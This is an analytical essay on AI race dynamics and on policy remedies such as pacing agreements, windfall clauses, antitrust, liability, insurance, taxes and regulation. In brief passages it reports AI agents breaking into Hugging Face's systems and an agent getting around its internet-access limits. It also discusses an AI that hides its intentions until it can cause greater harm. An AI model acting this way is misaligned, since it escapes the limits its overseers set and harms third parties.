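Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If the threshold rises at 80% of full speed, the cutoffs in the example fall to 2% and 8%. A developer that publishes its safety research may therefore also give its rivals more reason to hold back. In the example, the risk is the same however far the firms are above the threshold. If the risk instead starts at zero and rises slowly enough, racing can remain stable no matter how fast safety improves.

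Firms that begin above the threshold are in a harder position, because in this model a pause doesn't make existing systems safe, and the danger continues until safety catches up. If the risk is 10% a year and firms discount future profits by 15% a year, two evenly matched firms will wait for safety to catch up if that takes no more than about 3.2 years, and otherwise they will race.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

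Developers usually have more capable models in-house than the ones they sell, so a firm could speed up long before its rival noticed. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it. A firm that speeds up gains a lead during the delay and keeps it even after its rival starts racing in response. In the example, pacing holds with a delay of up to 3.3 years if the risk is 10% a year, but only about eight months if the risk is 6%.

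This is an argument for embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and follow its unreleased models. But they help in this way only if rivals learn what they find. A confidential report to the company's board may improve its safety work, but competitors still won't know what the evaluators found.

The model also assumes that a hidden AI system can't hurt anyone until the company deploys it. The attack on Hugging Face contradicts this, since one of the AI systems involved was unreleased. A firm that secretly speeds up may cause a disaster before its rival has anything to react to.

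*Racing to Ruin* assumes instead that a firm that stops can't start again, and that the danger ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, and knows that the other is rational, one can stop first and rely on the other to follow. This works because, past a certain level of risk, a firm gains too little from continuing once its rival has stopped.

The result is less encouraging when each firm suspects that the other may never stop, no matter what. They could still agree to stop on the same day, or one could stop first and hope the other follows. Learning sooner what the rival has done makes it safer to stop first. But it also undermines the agreed date, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it confirms that the other has stopped.

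Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with an extreme case. If their unit of time is a year, racing carries a 63% chance of disaster every year. Suppose each firm sees only an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. Stopping together can work if news takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average, and stopping first is worthwhile if it takes less than about seven months. Between those two delays, both firms race until disaster strikes. A moderate improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse, though in this example that range disappears once each firm thinks the chance that the other is willing to stop is above about 12%.

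### What the companies have promised and done

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for matching safeguards to the dangers of its models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change makes commercial sense because a pause hurts a company most when a rival is close behind, but that is also when the old pledge would have mattered most. Anthropic had not made the pledge to any particular party, so no one could hold it to the original wording.

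Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some work later that year. In August OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until the end of the month. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training again after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

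These pauses are evidence against the view that a company in a race can never pause, but they are weak evidence of mutual restraint. Each company was reacting to trouble with its own agents, which exposed it to lawsuits and embarrassment, and neither made its pause depend on what the other did. Gan also estimates that one developer slowing down alone achieves about a quarter as much as a limit on everyone, which suggests that such pauses are not enough on their own.

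On 12 September, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match this. Fudenberg and Koh note that Hassabis and Elon Musk also backed the idea of pacing. Evaluators are a sensible place to start, because a company can admit them without an agreement with other companies, and they make later agreements easier to check. But they don't slow development, which depends on companies coordinating their pace.

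Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignores it risks bad publicity and the president's displeasure. That displeasure may matter a great deal to a company that wants government contracts, but a president can overlook a breach by a company he likes.

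In early October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). California's November lawsuit against OpenAI may matter more for pledges, because it alleges that the company misled the public. If the state wins on that point, a safety promise could have legal consequences even without a signed contract, though companies could respond by promising less.

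### Sharing the winner's prize

A contract can go further than a pledge by changing what a developer gains or loses. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that AI companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, gain a lot from cooperating and lose a lot if nobody does. It also helps if a company loses little by being the only one to cooperate and gains little by cheating on the others.

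A windfall clause reduces the gain from cheating. The developer promises in advance to donate a large share of any extraordinarily large profits from AI to good causes, so winning the race is worth less to it. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' race between teams, in the version where everyone knows how capable each team is. There the leading team chooses a safety level of

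s = lead / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. If its lead is 0.25 and the enmity is 0.5, it chooses 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster.

Now suppose the winner has to donate 62.5% of its prize, and each team values a donated dollar at 60 cents, whoever donates it. The winner keeps 37.5% and values its donation at another 37.5%, so winning safely is worth 0.75 to it instead of 1. Only the part it keeps depends on which team wins, and that is half of the total value. The clause therefore halves the effective enmity to 0.25, and the leader chooses complete safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because it no longer runs a 50% risk of losing everything. The other team's payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.56.

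Teams may also want to sign before they know who is ahead. In Bova and colleagues' main example, two teams face a risk of about 23%, and both would pledge their entire prize if they valued a donated dollar at about 60 cents or more. Teams are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, and they rarely want to abandon the clause once they learn their positions.

The result depends on those 60 cents. If the teams don't care about the donations, the clause reduces the value of winning and the value of avoiding a disaster in the same proportion. The leader is then just as reckless as before, and neither team has a reason to sign. The clause suits founders who already want to give their money away, but not shareholders who want to keep it. Paying part of the windfall to the losing developers would also work on selfish companies, though rivals who agree to pool their profits risk violating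 antitrust law.

The money would also be hard to collect. The other signatories or the promised recipients could sue if the contract gave them that right, but Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. If developers handed over shares in advance that paid out only if profits became enormous, the recipients would at least not have to ask for the shares later.

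OpenAI's charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). If OpenAI did this, the leader could take its time. But the promise doesn't specify a beneficiary or who decides whether a rival is close enough or safe enough. A rival would find it very hard to enforce. OpenAI could sincerely believe in the principle and still conclude that no actual competitor qualifies.

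### Contracts with customers

Customers are better able to enforce a contract. They can insist on safety tests, prompt incident reports and the right to send in an auditor, and can stop paying or sue if the developer doesn't comply.

Suppose properly isolating its test environments would cost a developer $50 million a year. A customer that brings in $20 million of profit can't persuade it to pay for this by threatening to leave, but a government that brings in $200 million can, as can several smaller customers that all insist on the same clause. The isolation also protects people who aren't customers, because the developer uses the same test environments for every customer.

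However, a private buyer has little reason to use its bargaining power to protect strangers when it could ask for a discount instead. Tsoy's client firms, which each negotiated alone, had a similar problem. A government has a better reason to ask for protections, because its citizens are among the people at risk. Strangers usually can't sue under a contract they didn't sign unless it gives them that right, so a buyer that wants to protect them should include it. Buyers also need to know what to ask for, but Askell and colleagues expect customers to have very limited information about the dangers of complex AI systems.

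Developers can impose safety terms on their customers too. Their main way to enforce these terms is to cut off access, as OpenAI planned to do to SpaceX, but this costs them revenue.

### Promises that bind only if others join

A developer that fears being the only one to stop can sign a contract that takes effect only when its competitors have signed too. Bova and colleagues suggest this for the windfall clause, drawing on research into "assurance contracts", in which people pledge money to a project but pay only if enough others also pledge.

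In the earlier example, two firms deciding whether to pause at a 20% risk of catastrophe face a prisoner's dilemma. A contract that binds them only if both sign would work as follows. Signing is safe, because a firm whose rival refuses can keep racing and is no worse off than before. If both sign, each could still gain 20 by cheating, so the contract needs a penalty of more than 20. The firms could deposit the money with a neutral party beforehand, so that neither would have to collect it from a rival that had just won the race.

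Someone would have to decide whether a firm had cheated, and embedded evaluators could supply the evidence. A court or arbitrator could then release the deposit, provided the contract was legal. It is much less clear whose court would handle a contract between American and Chinese developers.

The contract also gives every developer a veto. A firm that puts the risk at 10% expects 15 if both race, so it won't sign an agreement that gives it 0. The others could let the contract take effect without that firm, but they would then have to hold back while the most optimistic developer raced ahead. They could also pay it to join. A payment worth more than 15 would be enough in this example, though it might encourage other developers to pretend to be optimistic.

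### The antitrust obstacle

Antitrust law protects customers from competitors who agree to charge more or produce less. A price war hurts the companies in it but benefits everyone else, so the law stops them from agreeing to end it. Askell and colleagues point out that a race to cut safety, unlike a price war, also harms the public. They also stress that companies can agree to maintain safety while still competing on everything else.

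A court might not accept this reasoning for an agreed pause. The professional association of American engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. Developers that agree to delay their next models are restricting output, and arguing that competition is dangerous may not be a sufficient defence.

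Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of antitrust action can discourage useful cooperation. The legal risk surely varies with what the companies want to do. Warning a competitor about a security flaw has little effect on prices or output, while setting a joint release date directly affects both. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share safety information.

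Regulatory guidance or new legislation could give companies more certainty about which kinds of safety cooperation are legal. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what the law already permits. Felstead also suggests legislation modelled on existing rules for information sharing and joint research, with "safe harbours" that protect companies as long as they stay within set limits. Guidance would be quicker, but a new administration can withdraw it, and it wouldn't necessarily stop customers or competitors from suing.

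Developers might also do without an agreement. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each firm watches the other's progress and adjusts its own, without needing to sign anything or even talk. American antitrust law is generally more tolerant of companies that respond independently to public information than of companies that make a deal, so published reports from evaluators could also reduce the legal risk. But executives who publicly invite their rivals to slow down could still attract a regulator's attention.

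Regulators have good reason to be careful, because a cartel could also call itself a safety agreement. They couldn't identify a cartel by its higher profits, since the two firms in the model earn more by pacing even when the danger is real. The agreement's terms would be more informative. A pause is easier to defend than a promise to release fewer AI models if it starts when a model fails a specified test, ends when the developer fixes the problem, and leaves prices alone.

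### What the nuclear industry did

American nuclear companies faced a similar problem in March 1979, when a partial meltdown at one plant, Three Mile Island, hurt the whole industry. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, a Live Science opinion piece by the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj. In December 1979, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety at every plant through inspections and shared lessons.

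Bhardwaj sees the nuclear institute as a model for AI. Developers could examine each other's systems before release, share information about accidents and let independent auditors check compliance. He accepts that such arrangements can turn into cartels or public relations exercises, and thinks they work only when a public authority backs them. The institute had that backing, since the federal regulator could shut down a reactor.

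The precedent is encouraging because it shows that fear for a shared reputation can persuade companies to accept inspection by their peers. But unlike AI developers, most power companies in 1979 had a regional monopoly, so a company that closed a reactor for repairs didn't lose its customers to a competitor. Power companies could also share what they learned without helping a competitor, and their reactors were much harder to hide than an AI model is.

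These differences matter for AI executives' proposals. Live Science reports that Musk has suggested peer review before companies release advanced models. A reviewer from a rival company would see valuable secrets and profit from any delay it recommended, so independent reviewers seem a better choice. Hassabis has proposed a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. The Authority can fine brokers or expel them from the business, and firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to it. An AI body without those powers could inspect only the developers that agreed to be inspected.

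## Can liability, insurance and taxes make developers pay for harm?

Unlike membership of a standards body, liability and taxes are compulsory for developers. Suppose a new model is expected to do $100 million of harm to strangers. Under liability law, the developer has to compensate the victims afterwards, so it counts their losses as a cost before it releases the model. An insurer charges the developer a premium in advance, which should rise with the risk. A tax on the expected harm costs the developer $100 million even if nobody gets hurt. In principle, each of these makes the developer bear a cost that would otherwise fall on others, but somebody has to prove or estimate the harm and collect the money.

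### Who has to prove what?

Under negligence, a victim has to prove that the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim only has to prove that the developer's system caused the harm. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it would have to show that OpenAI had isolated its test environment badly, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would only have to show that OpenAI's agents broke in, which OpenAI admits.

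If courts knew everything, negligence and strict liability would lead developers to take the same precautions. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and reduces expected harm from $300 million to $100 million. Under negligence, a developer takes it because a court would otherwise find the developer careless, and then owes nothing for the remaining $100 million of harm. Under strict liability, the developer also takes the precaution but still has to pay for the remaining harm. If the model would earn only $80 million after the cost of the precaution, the developer would release it under negligence but cancel it under strict liability.

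Nobody has settled what reasonable care means for frontier AI. Strict liability gives developers a reason to look for precautions that a judge would not think to require, which is one reason the law professor Gabriel Weil favours it. In his forum post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he argues that current American law falls short because victims must prove negligence and courts can rarely award large punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation.

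The main economic objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all of the harm while collecting only a small share of the benefit. If that share is as small as Nordhaus estimated, strict liability could drive useful products off the market. The objection is weaker for catastrophes, where the harm could easily exceed the product's total benefit.

### When the harm is larger than the company

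Strict liability also fails if the company can't pay. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected cost is

1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

so society should gladly spend $2 billion on a precaution that removes the risk. But a developer that can pay at most $100 billion goes bankrupt at that point, and the victims absorb the rest. Its own expected cost is

1% × $100 billion = $1 billion

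and it declines the precaution. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay the full damages it could owe and so they don't fully deter it. In this example the precaution is worth buying only for a developer with at least $200 billion to lose.

A disaster could cost a developer's owners more than the company's cash. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but its owners would also lose their shares. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company is expected to be worth more than $1 trillion. If a disaster would wipe out that value, the owners should want the $2 billion precaution. However, at $10 million a life, a disaster that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm, about ten times the company's value. Managers may also hope that the government would rescue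 them.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites strong evidence from environmental accidents that companies take less care when they can't pay for the damage, and evidence that compulsory insurance can help. Suppose a start-up worth $1 billion has a model with a 1% chance of doing $20 billion of harm. Without insurance, it can lose only what it is worth, so its expected loss is $10 million and it won't spend $50 million on a precaution that would remove the risk. If the law makes it insure the full amount, a fair premium is $200 million. An insurer that can verify the precaution will lower the premium by more than $50 million, so the start-up will take the precaution.

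The law has to require companies to buy this insurance, because a company gains little by insuring against damages it would never pay. But companies can't buy cover that nobody sells, and the same article puts the most that any company can buy commercially at about $20 billion, or 2% of the harm in the trillion-dollar example.

### Punishing the near miss

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe, through punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that reveals a much larger risk. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the reasoning that an AI that shows its bad intentions early will probably be shut down, while a more calculating one might wait until it could do far more damage. Ordinary compensation covers only the small harm that happened, not the larger risk the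 developer took.

In the trillion-dollar example, the developer already faces $1 billion of the $10 billion expected cost, which leaves $9 billion. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the same flaw will first cause a minor incident. A court that awards $30 billion in punitive damages for such an incident adds

30% × $30 billion = $9 billion

to the developer's expected cost. The developer can afford to pay $30 billion, so the threat is real, and the $2 billion precaution is now clearly worth buying.

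But if the chance of a minor incident is only 2%, the award has to be $450 billion, which is again more than the developer has. Weil concedes that his proposal can deter only the kinds of disaster that tend to follow smaller, more likely incidents. An AI that hides its intentions well might cause a disaster without any such warning.

Developers might also find it cheaper to prevent the minor incidents that warn of a disaster than to prevent the disaster itself. If $100 million of extra training stops those incidents without fixing the underlying flaw, the developer escapes the punitive damages and everyone else loses the warning. Weil replies that courts should award these damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. This removes the extra reward for suppressing warnings, but it also removes the deterrent wherever suppression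 is the cheapest option. And it doesn't stop a developer from hiding a near miss to avoid a $30 billion bill.

A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If it put the risk at 0.1% instead of 1%, the right award would fall from $30 billion to $3 billion. Weil's proposal would need a substantial change in the law, because even $3 billion would be hard to reconcile with existing limits on punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, so for an incident that did $10 million of damage they would usually have to be less than $100 million.

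Weil would also make developers carry more insurance as their models gain dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Very little of that insurance exists so far.

### What insurers will cover

Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report. A year earlier, OpenAI had reportedly obtained about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic's settlement of a single copyright case cost five times as much as OpenAI's reported cover.

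Insurers that specialise in AI told the Journal that the largest developers could face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers stand to gain from large estimates, but Anthropic, itself a developer, has also warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

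Insurers can cope with large losses better than with simultaneous ones. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims and will almost never get more than 25, so it needs to hold $25 million. If the businesses all use the same AI model and one fault would hit them all, the insurer will usually pay nothing but has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. The average loss is $10 million in both cases, but the insurer needs to hold 40 times as much money in the second.

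Many insurers have therefore prepared to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Few have used them so far. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered by policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, so insurers have not charged for it. The broker Marsh wrote to insurers in October that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would send clients elsewhere.

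If the exclusions spread, businesses that use AI will bear more of the losses themselves and should demand safer models. But they can't easily recover those losses from the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to the fees from the previous 12 months, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. A customer that pays $100,000 a year and loses $5 million can recover at most $100,000, unless an exception applies, such as the one for copyright claims. The limit doesn't bind third parties, because they haven't agreed to those terms.

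The policies that do cover AI could do more to improve safety, because insurers often run simulated tests to see how likely a model is to make mistakes. Munich Re and its customer agree on a level of accuracy, and the policy pays if the model falls below it. Underwriters also ask for evaluation results and records of bias tests. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) warns that an insurer can later use a company's answers to deny a claim, which gives the company a reason to answer honestly.

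Insurers have made other technologies safer. Trout, Dattani and Kvist point out in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurers paid for research into electrical fires and, later, car crashes. All three writers are linked to an AI insurer, though. The record in cybersecurity is much less encouraging. CSIS describes research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price, asked shallow questions about security and routinely reimbursed ransoms. Insurance also gives a company less reason to be careful, since somebody else pays for the accident, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's checks more than make up for this.

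The low limits also discourage scrutiny, because an insurer that can lose at most $50 million has no financial reason to investigate a risk of $50 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore recommends a compulsory scheme for catastrophic risks alone, run by a specialised insurer that the developers would ideally own together. The scheme would not let a developer insure itself through its own subsidiary, which would add no outside money or scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered this arrangement.

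### How a government backstop can bring the problem back

Some people in the AI industry want the government to pay for losses too large for insurers. Congress made a similar arrangement for nuclear power in 1957, when it passed the Price-Anderson Act because insurers wouldn't fully cover reactors. Each operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that covers, all the operators contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor. The insurance and contributions together come to roughly $16 billion. Operators aren't liable for anything beyond that, and Congress decides how to compensate the remaining victims.

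A limit like this helps victims if it comes with a guarantee of public money, but it can make a developer less careful. The table uses the earlier example of a developer that can pay $100 billion and has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. In the last three rows, the developer pays the first $20 billion and the government pays the rest.

| Arrangement | Developer's expected cost | What the $2 billion precaution saves it | Does it buy the precaution? |
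|---|---|---|---|
| No backstop | $1 billion | $1 billion | No |
| Free backstop | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | No |
| Backstop with a fixed fee of $9.8 billion | $10 billion | $0.2 billion | No |
| Backstop with a fee that depends on the risk | $10 billion | $10 billion | Yes |

The free backstop cuts the developer's incentive to take the precaution by 80%. The fixed fee covers the government's expected cost, but the developer pays the same amount whether or not it is careful, so the precaution is worth buying only if the fee falls with the risk.

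Besides having peer inspections and a federal regulator, nuclear operators share the cost of each other's accidents, so each has a reason to care how safely the others run their reactors. CSIS doubts that the nuclear model would transfer well to AI, because there are only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places, while businesses use AI in millions of processes. This is a serious problem for a scheme that covers everyone who uses AI, but a scheme for the few frontier developers would be much closer to the nuclear case.

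The US government's backstop for terrorism insurance, created after the attacks of September 2001, leaves insurers with part of the losses. They pay a deductible and a share of the losses above it, and the Treasury recovers some of its spending through surcharges on later premiums (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026, *We Dont Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*). If an AI backstop copied the surcharges, policyholders in general would pay them, and a careless developer might pay little more than a careful one.

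Carpenter and colleagues want to copy a different part of the scheme, in which the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail each year and requires insurers to estimate what it would cost them. The whole programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. A similar exercise for AI could help the government decide what to charge for a backstop, though insurers would estimate only the damage from a disaster, not its probability.

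Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that AI companies were asking for a liability exemption and shouldn't get one, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. His description wasn't quite fair to Amodei, whose essay had asked for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety with each other. But OpenAI had earlier supported an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI.

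### Taxing the risk

A fee that depends on the risk is very close to a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed in the 1920s that whoever causes an external cost should pay a tax equal to it. The tax should equal the marginal harm, which is the harm from one more unit. If each extra tonne of a factory's smoke does $40 of damage, a tax of $40 a tonne makes the factory cut its smoke wherever it can do so for less than $40 a tonne.

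For the developer in the example, the right tax is $9 billion, the part of the expected harm that liability doesn't cover. The tax should fall to zero if the developer buys the precaution. Unlike a lawsuit, it doesn't depend on victims surviving to sue or on the company surviving to pay them. It is also better targeted than a general tax on AI, which would discourage useful products along with dangerous ones.

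Unfortunately, no meter measures risk as it might measure smoke, so the government would have to tax something else:

- Computing power is fairly easy to count, but careful and careless developers would pay the same for equal amounts. The tax would discourage large training runs without rewarding precautions.
- A tax on revenue would miss models that a company hasn't released, including one of those that attacked Hugging Face.
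- Results on safety tests are closer to the actual risk, but a tax based on them would also reward developers for training models to pass the tests.

Even with a perfect measure of a developer's behaviour, a government would need to know the chance of disaster to set the right tax rate. In the example, the tax would be $0.9 billion if that chance were 0.1%, and $90 billion if it were 10%. The marginal harm also depends on other developers. If the danger depends only on the least careful developer, as in Polborn's model, extra recklessness by any other developer adds no danger until that developer becomes the least careful.

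A low tax could still help if it fell when the developer took genuine precautions. The $2 billion precaution would remove the whole tax, so any tax above $1 billion, added to the $1 billion of liability, would be enough to make the developer buy it. The government could set such a tax without knowing that the ideal figure is $9 billion, but it would need to be able to tell whether the developer had really taken the precaution, as would an insurer or a court.

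### Small lies and many victims

These remedies work best for harm with an obvious victim, and false statements by AI systems occasionally have one. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking at least $110 million from Google. It alleges that Google's AI search summary falsely said the state's attorney general was suing it, and that customers cancelled their contracts. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, the company claims it lost $25 million in sales in 2024. It can identify both the statement and the customers who left.

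Few victims can prove that an AI system caused them a loss. In 2025 a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist hadn't believed it, and the host couldn't show that he had lost anything. Someone who catches a disease from a neighbour with false beliefs about vaccines has an even harder case, because she would have to prove that the neighbour infected her, that the beliefs came from an AI system, and that the neighbour would otherwise have had the vaccine.

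When each loss is small, few people sue, even with good proof. If a shopping assistant misleads ten million people into overpaying by $5 each, the total harm is $50 million, but $5 is too little for any one victim to justify hiring a lawyer. If only one victim in 100 claimed, the developer would have to pay each claimant $500 to bear the full cost of the harm.

A class action lets one lawsuit represent all the victims. One such lawsuit led Anthropic to settle copyright claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. That case suited a class action because the authors' lawyers could list the books, Anthropic had treated them in much the same way, and copyright law sets minimum damages without proof of a loss. Chatbot users are harder to group together because each has had a different conversation, and a court may want to know who believed what. Many consumer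 contracts also make customers give up class actions and go to private arbitration. Lawmakers could make claims over deceptive recommendations more practical by setting a fixed payment for each one.

The lawsuits over chatbots and suicide avoid some of these difficulties by challenging the product's design instead of a particular statement. Adam Raine's parents accuse OpenAI of negligence. They also claim under strict product liability, which can apply even if a company wasn't careless, that ChatGPT had a defective design and lacked adequate warnings. They still have to prove that a defect caused their son's death, a claim OpenAI disputes.

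Courts have only begun to decide whether a chatbot counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's product-liability claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide to proceed where they concerned the app's design. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case won't produce a ruling from a higher court. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let individuals and governments sue.

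Section 230, part of a 1996 law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. Moody's Analytics argues that it may protect AI companies less, because their systems contribute materially to the content. When a chatbot composes an answer, its developer can't easily claim that somebody else wrote it, as a social network can with a user's post.

State attorneys general can act for people who would never sue, without signing up each victim first. A group of them began investigating OpenAI in June 2026, according to CSIS. Attorneys general can also demand internal documents, which matter a great deal in a case about design. A record showing that the company chose the more flattering version of a chatbot because people returned to it more often would be evidence about every user who received that version, while one user's transcript shows only that the chatbot flattered him.

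## Can regulation remove the penalty for being careful?

Regulation can require every developer to take a precaution before anyone is hurt, so that a careful developer no longer loses customers to rivals who skip it. Lawsuits usually begin after the harm has happened.

Suppose two developers are deciding whether to test a new model for an extra month. Testing costs $20 million and saves the developer $100 million in expected losses from accidents. A developer without rivals would test and gain $80 million. But a developer that tests while its rival releases early loses $300 million of profit to that rival, which leaves it $220 million worse off, so neither developer tests. If a law makes both test, neither takes customers from the other, and each gains $80 million.

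Developers would still be tempted to break such a law, because one that secretly skips the test while its rival obeys gains $300 million instead of $80 million. The law therefore works only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is more than $220 million. It also has to cover everyone who competes for the same customers, because a third developer outside the law could take business from both.

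Requiring safety work also isn't the same as limiting speed, because developers can train their next model during the month of testing. Gan's result on compulsory safety shares suggests that they would recover part of the lost time this way.

### When a weak standard lowers safety

A law can also bind the wrong company. Many businesses buy a general-purpose model and adapt it, for example to screen patients, and it may seem natural to regulate the medical product rather than the model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a weak standard for the adapting business alone can make the product less safe than no standard at all. In their model, events happen in this order:

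1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the provider of the model, for the specialist that adapts it, or for both.
2. The provider and the specialist agree how to split the revenue.
3. The provider decides how safe to make the model.
4. The specialist decides how much safety to add.
5. They sell the product and split the revenue. If either walks away earlier, neither earns anything.

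In the simplest version, safer products earn more, and each extra point of safety costs more than the last. Suppose every point brings in $1 million, the two companies split the revenue equally, and adding x points costs a company x²/100, in millions of dollars. Without a standard, each company adds 25 points, bringing the product to 50, because a 26th point would cost the company more than the $500,000 it would earn.

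Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 49. The provider knows that the specialist has to meet this standard whatever the provider does, so it adds nothing. That saves it $6.25 million and costs it only half a million in revenue. The specialist pays for all 49 points and keeps almost no profit, but walking away would leave it with nothing. The table shows what happens under different standards:

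| Minimum standard | Provider adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $18.8 million | $18.8 million |
| 38 for the product | 0 | 38 | 38 | $19.0 million | $4.6 million |
| 49 for the product | 0 | 49 | 49 | $24.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 50 for the model, 100 for the product | 50 | 50 | 100 | $25.0 million | $25.0 million |

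A standard of 37 or less has no effect, because the provider would lose more revenue than it saved by dropping to it. Standards set a little below what the market already supplies cause the damage.

In the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn a third more than they would without regulation. They couldn't have achieved this through an informal agreement, because once the provider had added its 50 points, the specialist would do best by adding only 25, leaving the provider with $12.5 million. The provider can foresee this, so it doesn't add the 50 points. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation, a motive similar to the wish for relief from a race discussed earlier.

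They also simulated products that differ in performance as well as safety, with one provider and three specialists. A standard for the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three products, while a standard for both the provider and the specialists did not.

The result depends on the companies splitting the revenue before the provider does its safety work, so the provider isn't paid less for doing a poor job. In Tsoy's model they bargain afterwards, which is probably why he doesn't find the same effect. The result also depends on the specialist being able to replace the provider's safety work, which may be impossible if the danger lies in what the model learned during its original training.

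Most importantly, the provider works on safety only because customers pay for it. If the harm falls on strangers and customers pay nothing to prevent it, the provider does little to begin with, and a weak standard can't reduce that effort by much. Weak standards are therefore a danger mainly for everyday reliability, where regulators should avoid weak rules that apply only to the businesses using AI.

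### What the law requires in December 2026

European Union law requires every provider of general-purpose models to document them. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, says the law also requires these providers to monitor their models after release and to use outside experts for testing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

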